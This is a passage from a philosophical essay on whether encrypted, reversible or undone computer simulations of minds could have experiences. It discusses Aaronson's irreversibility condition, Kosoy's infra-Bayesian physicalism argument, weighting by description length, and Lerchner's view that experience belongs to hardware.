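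This argument does not settle whether the backward pass contains experience of its own, or answer people who think that once every record is gone, there is no longer any fact about what happened. But if the argument is right, reversing a simulation does not undo the harm done in it. An operator who tortured a simulated person and then ran the simulation backwards would still have tortured someone, and would also have destroyed all the evidence.

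## The case that experience needs irreversible physical change

In several places, Scott Aaronson has explored the view that the heat and stray traces a brain gives off are part of what makes its thinking conscious, whereas the arguments for full experience treat them as by-products. In his 2014 talk, he suggested that besides performing the right computation, a conscious system must "participate fully in the Arrow of Time". It must keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations, irreversibly, into stable large-scale records. On this view, a machine that could undo everything it did would not be conscious.

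Aaronson had already worked out most of the physics behind this idea in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay mainly about free will. He restated the idea in *Can computers become conscious?* (2016), while replying to the physicist Roger Penrose. He doesn't fully endorse it in either of these or in the published talk. He calls himself sceptical of his own perspective in the 2013 abstract, and he introduced the talk as entertainment.

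Aaronson treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient. Stars and asteroids constantly produce lasting records, and he does not suggest that they feel anything. He also rejects the ideas that the brain is a quantum computer and that only a mind can cause decoherence. He aims only to give a principled reason for ruling some systems out, not to explain consciousness itself.

### From a microscopic event to a lasting record

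An ion channel, a pore in the membrane of a nerve cell, may at some moment either open or stay shut. Quantum mechanics can describe it as in a superposition, a combination of both possibilities. As long as nothing else in the world differs between the two, they can interfere with each other, and a sensitive enough experiment could show that both were present.

A superposition of an open and a shut channel lasts almost no time in a warm brain. Nearby molecules bounce off an open channel differently from a shut one, so the difference spreads to them and then to the molecules they hit, a process called decoherence. To see interference again, somebody would have to return all those molecules to a state that doesn't depend on whether the channel was open.

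Amplification takes the difference up to a scale that people can see. If the nerve cell was close to firing, an open channel may make it fire. The firing affects other cells, and the person says "yes" instead of "no". The state of one channel is then recorded in sound waves, a listener's memory and perhaps a signed contract, all of which other people can inspect and copy without disturbing them. Aaronson regards this account of the brain as a plausible guess that neuroscience has yet to confirm.

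It is harder to say why the process counts as irreversible. The basic equations of physics work equally well forward and backward in time, so someone who controlled every particle could in principle undo it. A commenter on the talk noted that physicists can recover lost coherence in the laboratory by controlling the surroundings better. He concluded that irreversibility reflects our lack of control and is not a basic feature of nature. Aaronson agreed, and turned to cosmology for a stronger kind of irreversibility.

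The expansion of the universe is speeding up and, as far as anyone knows, will carry most of the light now leaving the Earth beyond a horizon from which nobody can retrieve it. Once light carrying traces of an event is on its way there, no technology could collect all the traces and undo the event. The physicists Raphael Bousso and Leonard Susskind explored a similar idea about quantum measurement.

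No one has to read the record. In the 2013 essay, Aaronson gives the example of a Stegosaurus that may or may not have kicked a particular rock 150 million years ago. There is a fact about whether it did, even if the rock is lost and the information has left the solar system. Likewise, there is a fact about whether someone suffered, even if nobody ever finds the traces.

### The clean digital abstraction layer

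A condition that required only irreversible change would exclude very little. A laptop warms the room, and a Geiger counter amplifies the decay of one atom into an audible click. One commenter complained that every interesting physical object seemed to satisfy the condition, including a stapler. Aaronson replied that a system must do more than produce lasting records, because the amplification must also be inseparable from how the system works.

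Aaronson states this requirement in terms of a "clean digital abstraction layer", a large-scale description of a system that an outside observer could obtain without destroying the system. The description predicts the system's behaviour very accurately, given what is happening around it, and includes any quantum uncertainty only as random noise with known statistics. A system with such a layer fails Aaronson's requirement, however much heat it gives off.

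An engineer could copy a laptop's digital state without copying the motion of its atoms, by measuring the voltages in its transistors and loading the same pattern of 1s and 0s into a second laptop. Given the same inputs, both laptops would produce the same outputs, because the atoms jostling inside each transistor don't affect whether its voltage counts as a 1 or a 0. Two Geiger counters pointed at identical sources will click at different moments, but the clicks follow the same statistics, which anyone can calculate.

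Nobody knows whether a brain has a clean layer. Aaronson imagines tiny robots in a person's head recording how the nerve cells connect and how strong each connection is. That might be enough to build a copy that behaves like the original, apart from differences due to chance. But the robots might also need to record the states of individual ion channels, or something smaller. At a small enough scale, the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics would apply, which rules out copying an unknown quantum state exactly. An outsider might then be unable to give even reliable probabilities for what the person would do next.

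This means an experiment could refute the view but not confirm it. Aaronson says that if the robots succeeded, he would conclude that the view was wrong and the functionalists were right, since he takes it for granted that people are conscious. If they failed, we would know that brains differ from laptops in this respect, but not whether the difference has anything to do with experience.

The requirement is hard for a functionalist to accept because it excludes ordinary digital minds. A neuron-by-neuron simulation of a person would have a clean layer by design. Aaronson agrees that it would talk about its consciousness as eloquently as the original, but he thinks that people who could run its code on another computer and get the same remarks would eventually regard it as no more conscious than a book. He allows that an artificial mind might be conscious if chance microscopic events affected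 its parts, as they may affect nerve cells. He says that no two such minds would be alike.

In the 2013 essay, Aaronson raised a serious objection to giving unpredictability this kind of importance. In his example, a fully deterministic program converses like a human being. Across the room, a gerbil runs around in a box, and sensors send its movements to the program, which uses them to break ties between equally good options. The combined system is both intelligent and unpredictable, yet it seems absurd that connecting a gerbil could give the program something important that it lacked. Moving the gerbil closer doesn't seem to help either. Random noise in a brain is like a gerbil among the nerve cells, so the objection seems to apply there too.

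Aaronson answers that anyone could unplug the gerbil, replace it with another gerbil or a random number generator, and still have the same program. The gerbil is therefore part of the program's surroundings. It isn't obvious that anyone could replace the noise in a brain without damaging the thinking. Aaronson was defending a claim about freedom, but he needs the same answer for experience, where it is less convincing. If brains turn out as he suspects, the answer identifies a real physical difference, but it doesn't explain why being hard to remove would make noise matter to how anything feels.

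### Applying the two requirements to the three cases

Irreversibility and the lack of a clean layer are separate requirements, and the puzzle cases fail for different reasons.

| What runs | Does it leave irreversible traces? | Does it have a clean layer? | Could it be conscious on this view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living brain | Yes | Unknown | Yes, if it has no clean layer |
| A readable program on a laptop | Yes | Yes | No |
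| An encrypted program on ordinary hardware | Yes | Yes | No |
| A perfectly isolated reversible run | No | Yes | No |
| A run that someone exactly undoes | No | Yes | No |

An encrypted run on an ordinary computer gives off heat and decoheres like any other program, so requiring irreversibility alone does not exclude it. The view excludes it because it has a clean layer, which can be copied and predicted perfectly. An operator without the decryption key can copy the ciphertext and the evaluation key to a second machine, start both from the same state, and get the same ciphertext at every step, without knowing what the program is thinking. The view excludes the unencrypted program for the same reason, so it is little use to people who want to accept digital minds and reject encrypted ones.

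Aaronson gives a different reason for doubting that an encrypted run contains experience. He says a conscious system has to amplify microscopic fluctuations, and we can't assume that those fluctuations are encrypted. They are "in the clear", so they leak information. FHE protects data encrypted before it reaches the machine, but these fluctuations start in the hardware, so anyone watching closely enough could see them.

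Encrypting each fluctuation as soon as a sensor detected it wouldn't fix this, because the sensor would then be a detachable source of noise, like the gerbil, and the program would still have a clean layer. If the fluctuations were an inseparable part of the thinking, some of the thinking would happen unencrypted. Aaronson's argument therefore suggests that a mind meeting his condition couldn't be fully encrypted, but it doesn't show that a fully encrypted mind feels nothing. The unencrypted part might not reveal much, since someone could observe the fluctuations without learning what the mind was thinking about.

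Reversible runs fail the requirement of irreversible change, even though any real machine would leak a little heat. A quantum computer simulating a brain would also need fault tolerance, which spreads each piece of data over many physical parts so that the machine can find and correct errors. Correcting errors produces more waste heat. But if the method works, the heat carries information about the errors and none about the simulated thoughts, which stay protected from decoherence. The simulated thinking therefore stays reversible even though the machine running it changes irreversibly.

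An exactly undone run fails for the same reason and shows how the two requirements are connected. In the 2013 essay, Aaronson discusses Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which one observer puts another into a superposition of two mental states and then checks that both were present. The obvious way to check is to undo whatever produced the superposition, and the experimenter would have to repeat this many times to gather statistics. Aaronson felt "a sense of vertigo" when he asked what it would be like to be the subject. He thought it at least plausible that the subject feels nothing, for reasons connected with the experimenter's power over it.

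Reversing a mind and copying it both depend on the power to control its state completely. To detect interference between two slightly different states of a mind, an experimenter has to know and control every difference between them. Someone who knows a mind's exact state can also load it onto a quantum computer and put variants of it into superposition. The requirements that a mind be impossible to reverse and impossible to copy therefore both exclude minds that somebody else could control completely. This makes the view more unified than it first looks, but also stranger, because what somebody else could do to a mind is not obviously relevant to whether it feels anything.

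### Why Aaronson takes the condition seriously

Aaronson admits that he finds no independent argument for the condition convincing. He mentions that the sense of time passing seems central to consciousness, and that the passage of time depends on the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder tends to increase, but he doesn't rely on this. He argues instead that this one assumption would solve a series of puzzles that functionalists otherwise have to solve separately.

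One of these puzzles is about a lookup table that stores a person's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. The table would be far too big to fit in the observable universe, but functionalists still have to say whether it would be conscious, and whether the answer depends on anyone using it. On Aaronson's view it would not be conscious, because anyone could in principle copy the entries and predict every response.

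The condition also addresses the problem of Boltzmann brains, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. If the universe lasts forever, it will eventually settle into a thin, cold gas of particles. Very rarely, chance will bring some of these together into an exact duplicate of your brain, complete with false memories, which will have a thought or two before it freezes. Over an infinite time, this would happen infinitely often. Most observers with your present experiences would then be Boltzmann brains, which makes it hard to explain how you know you aren't one. If experience requires full participation in the arrow of time, Boltzmann brains have no experiences and the problem doesn't arise.

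A commenter asked about a larger accident, one that lasted long enough to amplify fluctuations and make records. Aaronson replied that the fluctuations should date from the very early universe, because an observer could in principle trace more recent ones to their source and learn their statistics. By the time Boltzmann brains appear, the universe has lost every detail of its early state. In 2016 Aaronson made this requirement part of his main proposal. It excludes the larger accidents, but it also makes your ability to feel pain depend partly on whether the noise in your brain originated in the early universe.

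Another commenter pointed out that puzzles about how many observers there are, and which one you should expect to be, also arise for brains in vats and split-brain patients. The commenter was suspicious of solving a problem that comes up in two situations by declaring one of them impossible. Aaronson accepted that ordinary brains raise such puzzles too, but thought copyable minds make them much worse. Someone can refuse to think of themselves as a random member of the human race, but it is harder to refuse when the other candidates have exactly the same experiences.

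Neat solutions are weak evidence when we don't know the right answers. Nobody has checked whether lookup tables or undone simulations feel anything, so the view that experience needs irreversible change gets little credit for implying that they don't. Boltzmann brains give the view somewhat better support, because many cosmologists want a reason to disregard them. But Aaronson points to a rival explanation from Kim Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack. They argue that the late universe is in an unchanging quantum state, so with nobody there to measure it, no brains appear. Someone could accept that explanation and still believe that laptops can be conscious.

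Aaronson's best defence is that most functionalists already require more than pure computation. They say that a program has to run on something physical, not just exist as mathematics. He asks why they should not also require it to take part in the arrow of time. A functionalist can answer that running physically is part of what implementation means, whereas giving off irretrievable traces is not. Still, Aaronson's condition has an advantage over a bare appeal to biology. It depends on physical facts that anyone could check in principle, and it gives no grounds for dismissing intelligent extraterrestrials just because their bodies are unlike ours.

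### The escaping photon and the question of degree

The example of the photon escaping from a sealed quantum computer shows that the condition needs either a threshold or a scale. Daniel Freeman, who imagined two simulated copies of himself talking inside such a computer, preferred a scale. He suggested connecting the simulation to the outside world a little at a time. At first, a random quantum event outside might trigger a faint measurement of one carbon atom in a copy's left eye. Later, it might warm the simulated room by one degree, then by ten. Then Freeman might get a button that controlled the heating, and finally a screen and a microphone for talking to the copies. The copies don't seem to suddenly join our arrow of time at any step in this series.

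Aaronson called this "a very fair reaction". It reminded him of people who told him after the talk that they would accept the view if he made it relative to an observer. On that version, people in a sealed simulation should regard one another as conscious, though we outside it should not. If aliens were simulating our universe, they would be right to treat us as automata, and we would be right to keep treating each other as people. Aaronson said he was fine with this.

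On the relative version, nobody has to identify which photon starts the experience, but there is also no plain fact about whether somebody is in pain. Aaronson said that if the aliens got in touch and proved that they could copy, predict and rewind us, we ought to agree that we are automata. When a commenter asked whether he would then accept that ethics needn't be concerned with him, Aaronson said yes. The commenter could not imagine any argument that would lead him to conclude that he himself wasn't conscious. This is a serious problem for the view, because a toothache would hurt just as much after you learned that somebody could rewind you.

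### Wolfgang's mirror

The commenter who raised the photon problem, wolfgang, then posed a harder one. A quantum computer sends out enough photons to meet the condition, but there is a mirror at the end of their path. In one position the mirror lets the photons escape into space, and in the other it sends them back, so that the computer's evolution stays reversible. A radioactive device sets the position with even odds. Wolfgang asked whether the computer would be in a superposition of conscious and not conscious, always conscious, or conscious half the time.

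Aaronson chose none of these, because he took the possibility of reversal as a sign that the computer was never conscious. He accepted the disturbing consequence that if advanced aliens could enclose the Earth in a perfectly reflecting boundary, human beings would never have been conscious, even if the aliens never came. But he preferred to say that, since we are conscious, discovering that aliens could do this would show that the view was wrong. He doubted that they could, because ordinary mirrors would fall apart or leak long before the scattered traces came back together.

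Aaronson's reply to wolfgang makes the condition stricter, which matters for undone runs. His remark in the talk about looking billions of years ahead suggests that what counts is whether the traces ever come back. According to the reply, a system fails the condition if somebody could have brought them back, even if nobody does. One advantage of the stricter version is that a random event next week can't determine whether someone is in pain today. But it needs a limit on what "could" means, because someone with unlimited control over matter could reverse anything. Aaronson's limit is whatever physics allows, so it depends on the structure of the universe.

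### A universe that sends everything back

In anti-de Sitter space, a possible universe that physicists study for its mathematical convenience, the boundary acts like a mirror, so nothing escapes. Light that leaves a planet eventually comes back, and given enough time, all the effects of decoherence are reversed. If experience requires truly irreversible change, nobody in such a universe could have experiences.

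Aaronson answers that our universe does not seem to be like that, and he speculates that this may be important. If cosmologists found that it was like that after all, he would conclude that his proposal had failed and that he should start over, not that people had never been conscious. This is reasonable, but it means that measurements of distant galaxies, which seem to have very little to do with whether a burn hurts, could refute a theory of experience.

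Black holes may pose a problem for this view. In the 2013 essay, Aaronson accepts that hardly anything inside a black hole would count as irreversible. A black hole with the mass of the Sun takes around 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate, so an outside observer has plenty of time to collect the radiation that may carry information about its contents. Combined with the 2014 condition, this suggests that an astronaut who fell into a sufficiently large black hole could lose all experience on crossing its edge, without noticing anything unusual.

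Luke Somers suggested repairing the view by requiring irreversible change only locally, while the thinking is going on. He reasoned that a person needs somewhere to put their waste heat, and in a closed universe would die of it long before anything came back. This version no longer depends on the fate of the universe or on events in the far future, and it fits the ordinary belief that people in a sealed box would keep feeling things until they died. However, it readmits some of the runs that Aaronson wanted to exclude. Somers's Alice gets rid of her waste in the usual way while she thinks, so she counts as conscious even if the operator later runs her and her room backwards.

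### Dependence on the far future

Aaronson could accept Somers's repair, but he would then lose his solution to the puzzle of undone runs. He prefers to let present experience depend on the far future. In 2016 he conceded that this would be fatal to his view if the laws of physics depended on which things are conscious, but repeated that they don't.

This defence strengthens the objection that people would then talk about experience for reasons unrelated to having any. Dan Haffey, commenting on the 2014 talk, suggested testing how serious this objection is by raising a population of simulated minds from infancy in a world where they learn language but never hear anyone discuss consciousness. If they came up with the idea of subjective experience by themselves, Haffey would take that as strong evidence that they meant the same thing by it as we do.

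Aaronson proposed two versions of the experiment. In one, the simulated minds believe that they are ordinary humans. In the other, they know that they are programs and can make exact copies of themselves. He agreed that his view would be in serious trouble if both groups said the same things about consciousness as humans do. But he expected the first group to write much the same books as we do, and the second to think about consciousness very differently once they saw how easily they could be copied.

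But even the result he expected would be evidence against his view. The first group would write our books without having any experiences, so experience would not be needed to explain why anyone writes them. The second group would show, at most, that people change their minds about consciousness when they learn they can be copied, which is not evidence about whether they feel anything.

Aaronson is also reluctant to act on the view. He says that the test of whether you believe a theory of consciousness is whether you would act on its moral implications. He thinks that deleting five of ten copies of an AI program would be at most a minor offence, and that this fits the view well. The view also suggests that deleting the last copy might be harmless, because there may be nothing it is like to be the program, but he says he would keep it to be safe.

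## The case that a computation no one could read contains no experience, or less

Aaronson's condition is little help to functionalists who accept that a brain simulation on a laptop would be conscious but doubt that an encrypted one would be. They could instead say that a machine carries out a computation only if someone could feasibly find and use the decoding map that reveals it, or only if that map is reasonably short. Functionalists need some limit on which decoding maps count anyway, but a limit they have other reasons to accept may not exclude encryption.

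### Maps that do the computing themselves

Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes what he calls the waterfall argument, a version of which has been used by philosophers including Hilary Putnam and John Searle. The laws of physics take each possible starting state of a waterfall to a different final state. Suppose we want the waterfall to run a program that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1, and 3 into 2. We label three starting states 1, 2 and 3, and label the final states they lead to 3, 1 and 2. Under these labels, the waterfall runs the program. This works for any number of states, so with enough labels the waterfall could be playing chess or even simulating a brain, which is a more worrying result for a functionalist.

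Aaronson replies by asking how someone would use a waterfall to choose chess moves. They would have to translate a chess position into a starting state of the water, wait, and translate the final state back into a move. Falling water has nothing to do with chess, so the translation would have to include all the computation needed to choose the move. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, another program plays equally well without it, using about as much time and memory. He doesn't prove this, but it is hard to doubt. If it is true, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, whoever is looking at it.

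Aaronson draws a general rule for such cases from complexity theory. Computer scientists often compare two problems by asking whether a machine that could solve one would help a translator solve the other. If the translator can solve both problems unaided, the comparison is uninformative, because the translator doesn't need the help. They therefore use a weaker translator, such as a machine whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Aaronson suggests that the claim that two computations are equivalent is likewise uninformative unless a translator too weak to perform either of them can demonstrate it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) adopts the same rule.

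The rule excludes the waterfall but not an encrypted mind. The map for an encrypted run is hard to find without the key, but anyone with the key can decrypt the machine's state with far less computation than it takes to simulate a brain. In the usual schemes, decryption consists mainly of multiplying, adding and rounding, which needs very little memory.

The decoding map is also hard to find only in a limited sense. For any particular encrypted run, there is a fast decoding program with the right key written into it. The security of FHE means that no feasible procedure finds the key in general. Aaronson discusses a similar gap between general and particular claims about chess. Theorems about how the difficulty of perfect play grows with the size of the board don't strictly apply to an ordinary board, where perfect play takes a fixed number of steps, something like 10⁶⁰. Somebody who wants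 to deny that encrypted runs contain experience must therefore either specify who has to be able to find the map or treat the map's length as a reason to reject it.

Even an ordinary brain might fail a test that requires someone to be able to find the map from its physical state to its contents. Commenting on *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, J Bostock saw no reason why someone who knew a brain's complete physical state should be able to work out its contents efficiently, and suggested that the hard part is finding the right high-level description, with or without encryption. Taylor answered that encryption presumably makes this search intractable. Cryptographers do design their schemes to defeat such searches, while brains faced no evolutionary pressure to do so, but it is not obvious why hiding the contents better should remove the experience.

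### Kosoy's argument about Alice

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of intelligent agents, proposed that the person being simulated must be the one able to connect the computation to the machine. She made this argument about Alice, the woman who uploads herself into an encrypted computer, in two comments on Aaronson's 2022 post. Kosoy concluded that Alice has no experiences there unless she knows the decryption key or has enough computing power within her own mind to find it by brute force.

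Kosoy begins by saying that Alice experiences something, such as reading an email, exactly when the universe runs the program "Alice" with that email as input. In this view, the universe runs a program exactly when its physical history would have been different if the program's output had been different. If an Alice simulated on a laptop chose to raise her left hand instead of her right, the laptop's voltages would be different, and anyone who understood the laptop could say how.

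The next step is to judge what "would have been different" by Alice's own model of the world, which combines her knowledge of physics and mathematics, including what programs do. Alice can't predict how her choices would affect the encrypted computer, so in her model its states are more or less random whichever hand she raises. By the test, the universe isn't running her program, and she shouldn't expect to experience anything.

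The argument depends heavily on that step. The ciphertext would be different if Alice chose differently, because an encryption of "left" is never also an encryption of "right" under the same key. A mathematician with unlimited computing power could see the difference. Kosoy can say there is no difference only because she judges by what Alice can work out.

Kosoy suspected that people inside black holes, real or simulated, have no experiences either. She guessed that the framework should define physical history by what observers could measure at the outer boundary of the universe, and working out a black hole's interior from such measurements seems intractable. She said she wasn't ready to do the precise analysis. Aaronson's condition also suggested that an astronaut who falls into a black hole would have no experiences there, but because the traces might come back out rather than because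 they are hard to read.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the bridge transform

The argument informally applies a theory that Kosoy and Appel designed, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, for an artificial agent that has to work out where it is in the universe. The agent knows its own program and looks for places where physics runs it. The agent is "infra-Bayesian" because, when it can't settle on one probability distribution, it keeps a set of them and plans for the worst case among them. Kosoy and Appel also assume that an agent's values depend on which computations the universe carries out, not on the physical states that carry them out.

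The agent has beliefs about possible physical histories and about possible "computational universes", each of which specifies what every program outputs. These two sets of beliefs can be connected, since someone who doesn't know what number a program will print may still be sure that the screen will show that number.

The bridge transform turns such beliefs into beliefs about which programs are running. Write γ for the true computational universe and φ for the physical history. The transform adds a set α, which contains all the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. It allows a combination of γ, α and φ if it meets two conditions:

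- γ is a member of α, because the physical facts cannot rule out the truth.
- If we replace γ with any other member of α and keep φ the same, the result still fits the agent's original beliefs.

If every member of α gives the same output for some program, the physical facts settle that output, and the program counts as running. (The full definition applies these conditions to probability distributions over combinations, which is how a program can run with some probability.)

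In a toy example that is not from Kosoy and Appel, a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is supposed to light up only if the output is 1. Suppose the output is 1 and the lamp is on. If the agent trusts the lamp completely, an output of 0 with the lamp on would contradict its beliefs, so the physical facts settle the output and the program is therefore running.

We can now encrypt the output by tossing a fair coin and reversing the lamp if the coin lands heads. An agent with no information about how the coin landed gives the lamp a 50% chance of being on, whatever the output. Changing the output from 1 to 0 no longer contradicts the agent's beliefs, so the physical facts may not determine the output.

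In intermediate cases, the physical world looks partly different under the two outputs. Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the size of the overlap then determines the probability that the program is running. If the lamp indicates the output correctly 90% of the time, it is on with probability 0.9 under one output and 0.1 under the other. The two distributions share 0.1 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so they overlap by 20%.

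| What the agent believes about the lamp | Chance that the program is running, original version | Chance in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| It always shows the output | 100% | 100% |
| It shows the output 90% of the time | At least 80% | 80% |
| A coin toss missing from the agent's physical histories may have reversed it | Anything from 0 to 100% | 0% |
| A coin toss included in those histories may have reversed it | 100% | 100% |

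In the original version, a set α with one member always passes the test because it contains no replacement for γ. The theory therefore gives only minimum probabilities, and the agent can never be certain that a program isn't running. Kosoy explained to Filan that any description of the world might be a coarse version of a finer one, and the finer details might be running extra programs. So the original theory could have shown at most that Alice isn't guaranteed to have experiences, not that she has none.

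It also allowed the agent to want a program to run, but not to want a program not to run, even if the program was a person in agony. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction by keeping, roughly, only the combinations with the largest sets α. The agent now assumes that the physical facts leave open everything they could. It can conclude that a program isn't running and prefer that outcome.

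Kosoy's argument needs this change, but the change means that an agent who is completely uncertain how computations relate to physics concludes, with confidence, that there is no connection between them. This is a bad feature in a test for suffering, because someone who had no idea how a machine worked could become certain that nobody inside it was in pain.

### Whose knowledge decides

The last row of the table raises a problem for Kosoy's conclusion. Suppose the coin is in another galaxy. The agent doesn't know which side is up, but it includes the coin in the possible physical histories. If the output is 1, the agent expects either tails with the lamp on or heads with the lamp off. If the output is 0, it expects either heads with the lamp on or tails with the lamp off. These possibilities don't overlap, so the program is certainly running, even though the agent can't read the lamp.

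The same seems to be true of Drucker's encrypted brain. Alice can know how decryption works without knowing the key, so she can know that the ciphertext here and the key elsewhere would, taken together, be different if she made a different choice. Destroying the key wouldn't change this, because a physical history, as Kosoy told Filan, covers the universe across space and time, so it includes the key's past. It seems that Kosoy's conclusion requires the histories in Alice's model to leave out the key, and that her not knowing the key isn't enough. Kosoy's comments don't address this.

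Suppose Alice's model does leave out the key, but Bob has a copy. Bob can predict how Alice's choices would affect the ciphertext, so her program is running according to his beliefs but not according to hers. This is acceptable in a theory of how agents should make decisions, since people with different information often have reason to act differently. It is harder to accept in a theory of pain, because whether Alice's headache hurts doesn't depend on whose information we use.

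Because Kosoy goes by Alice's beliefs, Bob at least can't make her conscious by buying a key. But if two encrypted copies of Alice thought the same thoughts all day, and only one had once memorised the key, only that one would be conscious. If the other copy had a headache and followed Kosoy's argument correctly, she would conclude that she had no headache. This is very hard to believe, for the same reason as Aaronson's claim that people could learn they were automata.

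Alice might also learn the key halfway through the run, perhaps from one of the emails. On Kosoy's informal version, her experiences would apparently begin at that point, though she would remember the whole morning. The formal theory may avoid this. Kosoy told Filan that the agent chooses in advance how to respond to everything it might observe and, strictly speaking, doesn't revise its beliefs as it learns. One fixed set of beliefs would then settle which programs run, so Alice's experiences would not begin when she learned the key. But then it would be unclear why her knowing the key during the run should matter.

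### Weighting experience by the length of its description

Penalizing a map for its length avoids having to choose an observer. In the thread *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the commenter who gave encrypted minds less weight was applying a general rule that an experience has more weight the shorter the description needed to locate it. The commenter also used this rule to explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains. A short statement of the laws of physics plus an address is enough to locate your brain, but one chance arrangement of particles in an endless universe would need a far longer address. The rule therefore solves one of Aaronson's puzzles without requiring irreversible change.

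Adele Lopez, another commenter on Taylor's post, supported a similar rule with an example that leaves out consciousness. In it, a simulated robot senses its surroundings and draws conclusions about them. Many maps could link the computer's physical state to what the robot "knows", and some of them would be absurd. Lopez thought that we can ignore the absurd maps in practice because we prefer simple ones. Taylor replied that she was assuming the real maps exist, whether or not anyone knows what they are.

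In its simplest form, the rule gives an experience a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that locates it. Each extra bit halves the weight. The commenter gave no figures, so those below are derived from the proposal.

The program that locates an encrypted mind must include a decryption procedure, whose length barely depends on the key's. If the program must also contain a 128-bit key, it is 128 bits longer, and the weight falls by a factor of 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An hour of encrypted pain would then count for as much as roughly 10⁻³⁵ seconds of the same pain in plaintext. Real FHE keys are longer, but software can generate them from a short random seed, and only the seed has to go into the program.

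However, the shortest program doesn't have to contain the key. It can try every 128-bit key until the decrypted states form a recognisable mind, though it might stop at the wrong mind if more than one key gives a sensible result. The program needs a test for recognising a mind, but the test is the same length however long the key is, so searching for a 256-bit key would make the program hardly any longer. If only the program's length matters, the commenter was wrong that the weight falls exponentially with the length of the key.

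The search could take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or around ten trillion years at a billion billion keys a second. To count this against the description, we need a measure that depends on running time as well as length. A common one adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program. The logarithm of 2¹²⁸ is 128, so the search adds as much to the total as writing down the key would.

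| How the program gets the key | Extra length due to the key | Extra steps due to the key | Fall in weight, length only | Fall in weight, length and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains it | 128 bits | Few | 2¹²⁸ | About 2¹²⁸ |
| Searches for it | Almost none | About 2¹²⁸ | Almost none | About 2¹²⁸ |

Penalising time restores the large discount, but it also discounts ordinary minds. If the program must simulate the history of the universe to reach a mind, doubling the number of steps adds one bit to the penalty. The same toothache would then have half the weight if it happened when the universe was twice as old. A defender could choose a measure that penalises only the time spent decoding, but would need a reason to treat decoding differently from the rest of the computation.

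There is also another way to get the key. If it is stored somewhere, the program can say where to look. Suppose it has to specify the key's position to the nearest cubic micrometre. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ such positions within a metre of the machine, so this takes about 62 bits, far fewer than 128. Moving the key from one metre away to ten multiplies the number of positions by a thousand, which divides the mind's weight by a thousand. At about 4,300 kilometres, giving the position takes as many bits as stating the key, and moving it further away makes no difference. (These figures ignore the bits needed to describe how the key is stored.)

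Unless the description-length view limits the program to information inside the machine, it therefore implies that experience fades with distance, which Taylor found implausible. That limit would be sensible, but it doesn't follow from a preference for short descriptions.

Anyone who holds this view also has to explain what the weight means. It could be the chance of finding yourself in that position, or how much the pain should matter to other people. It can't be how strongly the encrypted person feels the pain, because they complain exactly as much as the unencrypted one. If the weight is how much the pain should matter, we would have to care less about anyone whose address is complicated, encrypted or not, and few people would accept that as a reason for ignoring a neighbour in pain.

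### Reversible and uncomputed runs

Limits on decoding give little reason to doubt that reversible runs contain experience. The map from a reversible machine's physical states to the steps of its computation is as short and as easy to use as a laptop's, and a different output would have left the machine in a visibly different state. This is true whether or not the machine gives off heat.

The forward half of an uncomputed run also passes under infra-Bayesian physicalism, because it is enough that the middle of the physical history would have been different if the answer had been different. In the four-bit example of uncomputation, the third bit is 1 between the two Toffoli gates, and would have been 0 if the answer had been 0. The second gate removes this difference from the machine's memory, but the difference remains part of the physical history.

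*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives some support for extending this to quantum computers. It describes a simple agent that records its observations on a memory tape in a world that evolves reversibly. The physical facts in the model include the possible results of measurements at every time step, so an intermediate state counts even if the final state shows no trace of it. The model can also treat an agent as more likely to exist partway through a history than in any of its continuations, as if some branches of the world had disappeared. In standard quantum mechanics, the probabilities of the continuations add up to the probability of the earlier stage. The paper doesn't discuss uncomputed minds, but its model leaves room for an experience that happened but that nobody later remembers.

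Weighting experiences by description length gives a similar result for the forward half. A program can locate a thought by specifying when and where it occurred, and reversing the machine later doesn't make that address longer. For the backward half, the program would need only a few more bits to read the states in the opposite order. So if a mind running backwards has experiences at all, this rule would give them nearly as much weight as the forward experiences they retrace.

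## The case that experience belongs to the hardware and not to the program

Functionalists disagree about whether an encrypted machine runs the right program, and about who has to be able to tell. Other writers argue that a program cannot have experiences at all. If anything about a computer feels, they say, it is the physical object with currents moving through it. On this view, encrypted, reversible and uncomputed runs puzzle us only because we ask which program is running, when we should ask what the machine is physically doing.

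### Lerchner's mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Alexander Lerchner, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument of this kind. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but presents the argument as his own, not the company's. He asks where the decoding map that implementation requires comes from. The map connects voltages to concepts such as "red" or "three o'clock", which Lerchner thinks exist only in creatures that have had experiences and noticed what those experiences have in common. In his view, such a creature, which he calls a mapmaker, has to connect the two.

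A transistor can settle at a stable voltage on its own, which Lerchner calls discretization. But somebody has to decide that this voltage and nearby voltages count as the symbol 1, which he calls alphabetization. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the chip, but it makes no difference to the computation, because both voltages count as the same symbol.

Lerchner illustrates this with a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Under one decoding map the sequence is a melody, under another it is the same melody backwards, and under a third it is a stream of stock prices. Nothing about the voltages favours one map over the others. He concludes that functionalists have the order wrong when they say that physics produces computation and computation produces consciousness. He thinks that physics produces consciousness, conscious creatures form concepts, and only then can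 anything count as a computation, so a computation couldn't have produced the first mapmaker.

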